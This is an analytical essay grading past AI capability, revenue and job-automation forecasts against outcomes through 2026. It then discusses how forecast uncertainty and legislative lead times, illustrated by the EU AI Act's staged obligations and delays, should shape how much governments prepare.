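Some AI forecasts with specific numbers and dates are now old enough to check. Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been too low. Well-known predictions that AI would take over a particular job by a particular year have often been too early, while forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by 2026.

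### Competition mathematics and exams

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. The best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025, a figure that Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%, a level reached about three years earlier than forecast.

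Hypermind's forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where the best system got about 68%. This result and the one on MATH both fell far outside the range they considered likely. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, but this doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a system passing 50.3% on MATH even by 2026.

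On the contest's other two benchmarks, scores rose somewhat faster than forecast for video recognition and somewhat more slowly for images altered to fool a classifier. The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The forecasts would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier.

A larger tournament in 2022 went the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

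| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A single row of the table proves little, because an event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. The four outcomes weren't independent, since better language models improved all four results. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' numbers and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. If they always happened together, the chance would have been at most 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, which is still a poor result for the forecasters but a far less damning one.

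The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Their low AI forecasts therefore don't seem to come from general pessimism about technology.

Part of the superforecasters' error was misjudging what AI could do at the time. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) points out that in the tournament's opening stage they were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. A system had reached 50% at about the time they were answering, which they had not anticipated.

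### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

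| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped to 24%.

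Forecasters did much worse at predicting 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August and later published a scorecard, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports predicting that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

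The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. It expected models to score 14% in 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but they reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd had predicted 23%, and puts the best end-of-2025 score at 53%.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about progress in percentage points instead of log-odds. Both mistakes were avoidable in principle. The 421 respondents had correctly predicted about 40% for the end of 2025, so a forecast of 32% for a year later was too low.

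On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too low. By November, METR was reporting success on tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of the original range, so the forecast was too low but not wildly overconfident.

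The expert panel had more information but did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the panel had in effect predicted almost no further progress for the rest of the year.

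### An unsolved mathematics problem by 2054

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields medallists published a declaration of alarm a week after the September result.

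Other forecasters were closer, but most still underestimated the pace of progress. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

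Another forecast was too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades forecasts, correctly marks this false. But McLau was less than a year too early, while the median researcher was about 28 years too late. Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses would count McLau's as a failure and leave the researchers' forecast open until 2054.

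The researchers may not have thought very hard about the question. Steinhardt noticed that experts forecast better in formal contests, where they gave numerical predictions for small rewards, than in casual conversation. A long survey of future milestones is probably closer to casual conversation.

### Forecasts of a plateau

Many people expected progress to level off. Dean and Lifland note that at the end of 2024 people were widely discussing whether AI was "hitting a wall". Epoch AI later estimated that progress had already sped up in April of that year, but a few months of data weren't enough to show the acceleration at the time.

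Sceptics who saw progress as slow also underestimated it after the predicted wall failed to appear. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a forum post, describes the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to o3-mini as moderate, and progress as "pretty slow and incremental". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) Its headline prediction isn't due for another three years and may well turn out right. But the post greatly understated the pace of benchmark progress, as did the levelling-off curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

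None of this rules out a plateau in 2027 or later. Most plateau forecasts had no date, so they cannot be graded while progress continues. The forecasts that implied a levelling-off by 2026 all underestimated progress.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It included many numbers so that people could check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75% as more data came in.

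At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it places two years ahead takes three years and one month, and at 75% it takes two years and eight months. The scenario was therefore too fast, but it was far more accurate than most forecasts of the same period.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy, which the single percentage does not show. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

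The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. There are also two versions of their forecast for METR's 80% time horizon, because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace forecast in one version and 66% in the other. They disclosed all of this, but a reader who saw only "65%" would think the measurement more exact than it is.

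Todd points out that the scenario described the single path its authors thought most likely, not their median date, which they thought had even odds of being beaten. The most likely date usually comes before the median, because delays can be very long while progress can only be so much earlier than expected. Its authors should therefore have expected some lag behind the scenario.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

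The best-known forecasts that were too high concerned jobs such as driving. According to a commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was at most a year away. He did not say how uncertain these forecasts were. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but Tesla's owners spent a decade with an unfinished feature.

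In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this as a miss, since radiologists were not obsolete by 2021. It also marks down predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true.

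Image recognition improved greatly in the years after Hinton spoke, but his forecast failed because radiologists do more than recognise images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. A car that drives well 99% of the time can still be far from replacing a driver, because accidents happen in the remaining 1%.

Dario Amodei's prediction about code also missed. His own company, Anthropic, passed 90% in September 2026, well after the date he gave. Todd found that AI company leaders were generally a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That rule works for Amodei's forecast if the forecast is taken to cover only Anthropic, but it doesn't work for driverless cars.

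Another forecast, from Anthropic, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* quotes the company's statement to the US government in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields. AI has met that standard in mathematics. The evidence for most other fields is much thinner, though the forecast period has not ended.

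### Revenue

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' sales more than they underestimated benchmark scores. The 421 respondents to the 2024 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If forecasters had simply confused test scores with usefulness, they would probably have overestimated sales.

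About half of that error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but this relied on an August number for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents predicted 3.4-fold growth from the figure they were shown, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the growth forecast by a factor of 1.4, which together made the revenue forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

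Revenue forecasts were again too low in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. Some later reports of OpenAI's revenue were lower than earlier ones, but the combined total still exceeded the forecast. Anthropic was at around $65 billion in September, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $115 billion. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, although its scenario was too fast overall. It had expected the largest AI company to earn only $38 billion at that point.

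Not everyone was too low. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks too high.

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, not how much work it replaces. A company can spend heavily on coding agents and keep all its programmers, so sales could beat almost every forecast even as predictions about radiologists and drivers failed. The share of work tasks that AI assists with is a more direct measure of use. Most of the expert panel expected it to be about 4% by the end of 2025. It was higher, at 5.7%, but more than 90% of tasks were still done without AI.

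### Output and employment

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on gross domestic product or employment by 2026, and Todd finds that it hasn't had one. Cautious forecasters have been most accurate on this question.

Being right that AI would have no visible economic effect in 2026 is weak evidence for being right about 2029. The $115 billion in annualised AI revenue is around 0.4% of annual US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad, so AI sales could be double a forecast and still be hard to see in national statistics. But if they tripled each year, they would equal a little over 1% of that output after one year and about 3.5% after two. Revenue isn't the same as a gain in output, and growth that fast may not last. The arithmetic shows only that a forecast of "no visible effect" can be correct for years and then quickly become wrong.

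Longer forecasts show a strange gap between AI's expected abilities and its expected effect on jobs. In October 2023, Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116.

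Slow adoption by employers, regulators and customers probably doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because the question was about when occupations *could* be automated, and a machine that does every task better than a person can presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answer. It also notes that the median for the first question had been 2060 only a year earlier. A policymaker could accurately quote either 2047 or 2116 from the same researchers, which is a good reason not to plan around either date.

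### Did extrapolation beat expert judgement?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

This result covers 38 questions, many of them about nuclear weapons, disease and energy. The simple rules did well partly because rare events didn't happen and slow trends continued. A rule that predicted no change would have done very badly at forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark, so we can't conclude from the overall result which method is better for AI.

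Time horizons allow a more direct comparison. This table extrapolates from the time horizons that forecasters knew about, using METR's doubling times since 2019 (196 days) and since 2023 (131 days), both available in January 2026. The 80% row is rougher because it uses doubling times measured at 50%.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 196-day trend | 131-day trend | Human forecast | Reached so far |
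|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, from 5 hours in November 2025 | 21 hours | 42 hours | 24 hours (Cotra) | about 40 hours |
| 80% horizon, from 1.5 hours in April 2026 | 3.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours (expert panel) | 3.1 hours by May |

The expert panel's forecast was lower than even the slow trend. Cotra started from the slow trend and raised it a little, which improved the forecast but not by enough. In both cases the faster trend appears to do best. (Todd's own forecast for the 80% horizon was six hours, and in October it seemed on track.)

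But METR had also published a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024, which gives a 50% horizon of about 114 hours. That is probably much too high. Someone relying on extrapolation in January still had to choose between 21, 42 and 114 hours, and the method gave no basis for preferring one.

The same problem is more extreme on FrontierMath. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. A year earlier it was either 2% or 24%, depending on whether it is measured just before or just after OpenAI announced o3. Repeating the year's gain in log-odds gives a forecast for the end of 2026 of 96% from the lower starting point and 60% from the higher one. The score had reached 94% by September, so the first forecast was close and the second was far too low, even though their starting points were only a few weeks apart.

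Experts can also extrapolate a trend too far. On SWE-bench Verified, some of the 421 respondents argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was seven points too high.

The evidence therefore favours starting from a recent trend and departing from it only for a stated reason. For example, in his second attempt, in July 2022, Steinhardt listed specific ways models might improve at MATH, such as larger models and better use of step-by-step reasoning, and estimated the gain from each. The results a year later were close to the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but were again far too low on MMLU.

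### Should the next forecast be higher?

After several misses in the same direction, it is tempting to raise the next forecast by the size of the average miss. That is usually too much. Suppose a forecaster's errors combine a lasting bias with fresh bad luck each time. Before seeing any results, one expects the bias to be around zero, with a standard deviation of *b*. The luck has a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* independent forecasts, the best correction is

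average miss × *b*² / (*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

In an invented example with *b* = 0.5 doublings and *s* = 1 doubling, three forecasts were too low by an average of one doubling, so the forecaster should raise the next one by 0.43 doublings. If all three missed because of the same surprise, they count as a single forecast, and the correction falls to 0.2 doublings.

AI forecasts are far from independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and the Millennium problems all tested the same few models in the same 18 months, and reasoning models improved the scores on all of them. The many underestimates in 2025 and 2026 are therefore closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones. The misses of 2021 and 2022 involved an earlier generation of models, so they are better separate evidence of a bias. Musk's promises aren't independent either, since one mistaken belief about driverless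 cars could have produced all of them.

People who revised their forecasts after a miss have had mixed results. Steinhardt's group of forecasts improved, but the revised forecast of time horizons in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was too low. An eight-hour horizon by August 2025 had seemed possible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. *My AGI timeline updates* therefore cut the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. That pace would have produced a horizon of about 11 hours by September 2026, but the one METR reported was more than three times as long.

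Cotra may have overcorrected upwards. In March, after deciding that 24 hours was too low, Cotra guessed that horizons would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026. If the 40-hour working week in METR's November update is about right, another doubling by New Year would bring horizons to only 80 hours. Longer tasks are harder to measure, so the comparison isn't exact, but the original range of 15 to 40 hours may end up closer than the March guess.

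In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten other predictions from January. Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It seemed on track to make a four-minute film, but it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done one, producing publishable mathematics, and was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

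If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the August results were roughly on track for that. Cotra still judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but did not automatically raise the probability of more extreme events such as full automation of AI research. The tasks on the list were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Lifland and colleagues did bring their forecasts forward sharply in November, though they cited new evidence about research speed as well as their earlier misses.

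Whether past forecasts look too high or too low also depends on who compiles the record. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", and bold claims tend to attract the most attention, so its list is bound to contain many that were too high. Todd scored 18 months of unusually fast progress, much of it on benchmarks, and found forecasts that were too low. A fair record would need every forecast from a list fixed in advance, like the 2022 tournament's. Of that tournament's 172 questions, 134 still had no answer when the Forecasting Research Institute graded the first batch, and the next large group comes due in 2030.

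So far, short-term accuracy has been little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' beliefs about long-term risks. In the survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Any correction should also apply only to the kinds of targets that forecasters missed. The record since 2021 is a good reason to raise cautious forecasts of AI revenue and next year's mathematics or coding scores somewhat, but not to predict that AI will replace radiologists sooner.

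## What a forecast is worth to a policymaker

A legislator who has a forecast must still decide what to prepare for, how thoroughly and when. The argument's fifth premise is that a forecast of capability is a sound basis for policy, and whether that is true depends on how much the forecast improves those decisions. Even a very uncertain forecast can improve them a lot, but the best level of capability to prepare for is usually not the forecast's central estimate.

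### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a policy and the policy taking effect. During that time officials write guidance, agencies hire staff, companies redesign products, and AI systems keep improving. Over a lead time of 20 months, time horizons would grow about sevenfold if they double every seven months, and about 47-fold if they double every 3.6 months. By the time a rule takes effect, it will apply to newer systems than the ones legislators designed it for.

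Some rules remain more useful than others as AI advances. A ban on forging someone's voice works just as well when the forgeries improve, but a requirement to check a program's output against an answer key is much less useful once the program books flights instead of answering questions.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that the Commission wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would face strict obligations that a spam filter would not. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into thousands of products. Its 108 pages used the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters'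 *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023).

Uuk disputes the popular story that ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, took the negotiators by surprise. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. That November Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took up the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the governments had agreed on some obligations for providers.

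The European Parliament acted later. In February 2023 Dragoş Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. Two months later members postponed a committee vote because of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. A small group reworked the text in 11 days, and Parliament adopted its version in June. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the 36-hour negotiation that produced a deal with member governments on 8 December 2023.

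Uuk has an interest in showing that the early warnings mattered, but the Council's moves in 2021 and 2022 support the claim. The people who gave those warnings only had to notice that a model with many uses doesn't fit a law organised by use, and to expect such models to keep improving. They didn't need to predict ChatGPT or its release date. The weak conclusion, that progress will not stop now, was enough to start work on the rules. In Parliament, though, only a popular product changed the lead negotiator's mind.

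Under the final text, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most also have to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. The dates below follow Uuk and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

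| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those obligations, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban, added in 2026, on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
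| 2 August 2027 | Obligations for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The first obligations on general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act applied more than four years after the Act was proposed, and the Commission could enforce them only after more than five. But legislators could still rewrite the text until the deal in December 2023, so a forecast had to cover only the 20 months from then until the obligations applied, or the 32 months until the Commission could enforce them. At the time of the deal, the leading models had time horizons of a few minutes. By August 2026, horizons were too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

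This has caused fewer problems for the broad parts of the law than for the specific ones. The definition of a general-purpose model, as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, still fits today's models. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) finds that the law covers AI agents in principle but that several requirements suit them badly. For example, the accuracy requirement is written for outputs that are right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The law also requires a way to stop a high-risk system, which doesn't help much if the agent has already made an irreversible payment. Most of these requirements don't apply until December 2027 or later, so the people writing the technical standards still have time to address agents.

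### A deadline that moved

Lead times are hard to forecast too. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards showing companies how to comply with the high-risk rules. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second one that August, and had published one standard by October 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, with final dates in case the standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators chose fixed dates instead. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied. The change did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

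The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk AI, citing missing standards and member states that had been slow to set up authorities rather than AI progress. The delay was 16 months for uses such as hiring, and in that time AI time horizons would grow about fivefold if they doubled every seven months and 22-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months. Someone who in 2024 predicted AI progress perfectly, but not the delay, would still have prepared the rules for the wrong generation of systems.

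### How much to prepare for

A government can usually choose how much to prepare. For example, it can design a power grid's defences for attackers with AI at today's level, four times that level or a hundred times that level. Preparing too little leads to harm it could have prevented, while preparing too much wastes money or burdens companies.

Suppose AI turns out to reach level *X* and the government has prepared for level *x*. Each unit of preparation too few costs *b*, and each unit too many costs *h*:

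cost = *h*(*x* − *X*) if *X* is below *x*

cost = *b*(*X* − *x*) if *X* is above *x*

Now suppose the government considers preparing for one more small unit. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that AI stays at or below *x*. With that probability the extra unit is wasted and costs *h*. With probability 1 − *F*(*x*) it is needed and saves *b*. The extra unit is worth buying as long as

*b*(1 − *F*(*x*)) > *h* × *F*(*x*)

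and the government should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

*F*(*x*) = *b* / (*b* + *h*).

This level is called a quantile of the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) presents the same result for users of weather forecasts. There, each unit of protection costs *C* and each unit of unprotected damage costs *L*, so *h* is *C* and *b* is *L* − *C*.

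If under-preparing is four times as bad as over-preparing (*b* = 4, *h* = 1), the government should prepare for the 80th percentile, the level that AI has an 80% chance of not exceeding. In a normal distribution, this is 0.84 standard deviations above the median. The earlier illustration with independent shocks had standard deviations of 0.52 doublings one quarter ahead and 2.45 doublings twelve quarters ahead. The 80th percentile is therefore 0.44 doublings above the median one quarter ahead (1.35 times the median) and 2.06 doublings above it twelve quarters ahead (4.2 times the median).

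The median forecasts were for AI to grow 1.4-fold by next quarter and 64-fold in three years, so the government should prepare for growth of about 1.9-fold and 270-fold respectively. The next table compares the average loss from three plans, where preparing for one doubling too many counts as a loss of 1.

| Plan | One quarter ahead | Twelve quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for today's level | 2.2 | 24 |
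| Prepare for the median forecast | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Prepare for the 80th percentile | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Ignoring the trend is by far the worst mistake here. Over twelve quarters, planning for the median forecast instead of today's level removes about 80% of the loss, even though the forecast is uncertain by a factor of 5.5 in each direction. Planning for the 80th percentile instead removes 30% of what remains.

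For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to set up an agency, the government should act if the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. If the agency costs a tenth of that loss, any probability above 10% is enough. Two experts who put the probability at 30% and 70% disagree a great deal, but both should support the agency. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues distinguish a forecast's quality from its value for this reason. Settling the experts' dispute would greatly improve the forecast without changing the decision, while a small revision from 12% to 8% would reverse it.

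### Disputed costs

The quantile rule needs a ratio of costs, which people may dispute as much as the forecast. In June 2026, Parliament approved the delay to the high-risk rules by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several groups thought the simplification didn't go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic. A better forecast of AI progress would not have settled these disputes, because they were about how much the rules cost and what they protect.

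The effect of such disagreements depends on how uncertain the forecast is. This table gives the best level to prepare for, as a multiple of the median.

| Cost of under-preparing to over-preparing | Percentile | One quarter ahead | Twelve quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20th | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 80th | 1.35 | 4.2 |
| 9 to 1 | 90th | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 99 to 1 | 99th | 2.3 | 52 |

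If two legislators accept the same forecast but have opposite views of the costs (1 to 4 and 4 to 1), the levels they should prepare for differ by less than a factor of two next quarter, but by a factor of 17 in three years. Narrowing the forecast may be an easier way to reach agreement on long-term policy than changing people's views of the costs, though neither is easy.

### Harms that nobody can undo

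The derivation also assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the shortfall, so that falling short by two doublings is exactly twice as bad as falling short by one. Some harms instead rise suddenly once a threshold is crossed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. The dangers they describe include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

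Suppose that, on top of the steady costs, the government takes a one-off loss of 20 whenever AI exceeds the level it prepared for. For the twelve-quarter forecast, the best level to prepare for then rises from the 80th percentile to about the 95th, or from 4.2 times the median to about 18 times. The exact figure depends on the far end of the distribution, which is the part forecasters know least about.

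Preparation can also be hard to reverse. A government may struggle to close an agency, and companies that leave because of a strict law may not return after legislators repeal it. These effects make over-preparing more harmful, so irreversibility alone isn't always a reason to do more. It depends on whether too much or too little preparation would be harder to correct.

### When the forecast itself is wrong

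Preparing for the 80th percentile is only worthwhile if AI stays below it 80% of the time. If the median of the twelve-quarter forecast is two doublings too low, the stated 80th percentile is actually the 51st, and the government has almost no safety margin. METR's central forecasts made from different starting dates differed by 6.7 doublings, so an error of two is small by comparison.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues note that users can correct an unreliable forecast if they know its record. A user who wants to act when the true probability is 10% can find the stated probability at which the event has happened 10% of the time, and act at that level. Their own study of sunshine forecasts used measurements from 32 German weather stations over two three-month periods, but AI forecasters have only a few independent misses to learn from, so a correction based on them would be rough. A government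 can instead widen the forecast's range. Allowing for correlated shocks raises the twelve-quarter standard deviation to 3.28 doublings and raises the best level to prepare for from 4.2 to 6.8 times the median.

### Policies that change the trend

Legislators need a separate forecast for each policy they are considering, including doing nothing, because an AI policy can change how fast AI improves. For example, if a law slows progress from 0.5 doublings a quarter to 0.4, AI improves 28-fold in three years instead of 64-fold. A government that prepared for the original forecast would then have prepared for more progress than occurred, and critics could conclude that the forecaster was wrong when the law had worked.

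Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the EU market before the new rules apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to release systems just before the deadline. The incentive is probably weak for products they expect to redesign every few months, and stronger for those they expect to leave largely unchanged.

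### From capability to effect

Laws are meant to change what happens to people, and that depends only partly on what AI can do. A system can't replace workers if employers don't use it. A dangerous ability is less of a threat while only a few companies have it, and an attack that succeeds against one target may fail against a better defended one.

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent shows why forecasts should cover access as well as capability. Convincing synthetic faces existed by 2017, but the EU justified the ban in 2026 by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems. A forecaster who had correctly predicted photorealistic forgeries would still have needed to predict when ordinary people would have apps to make them.

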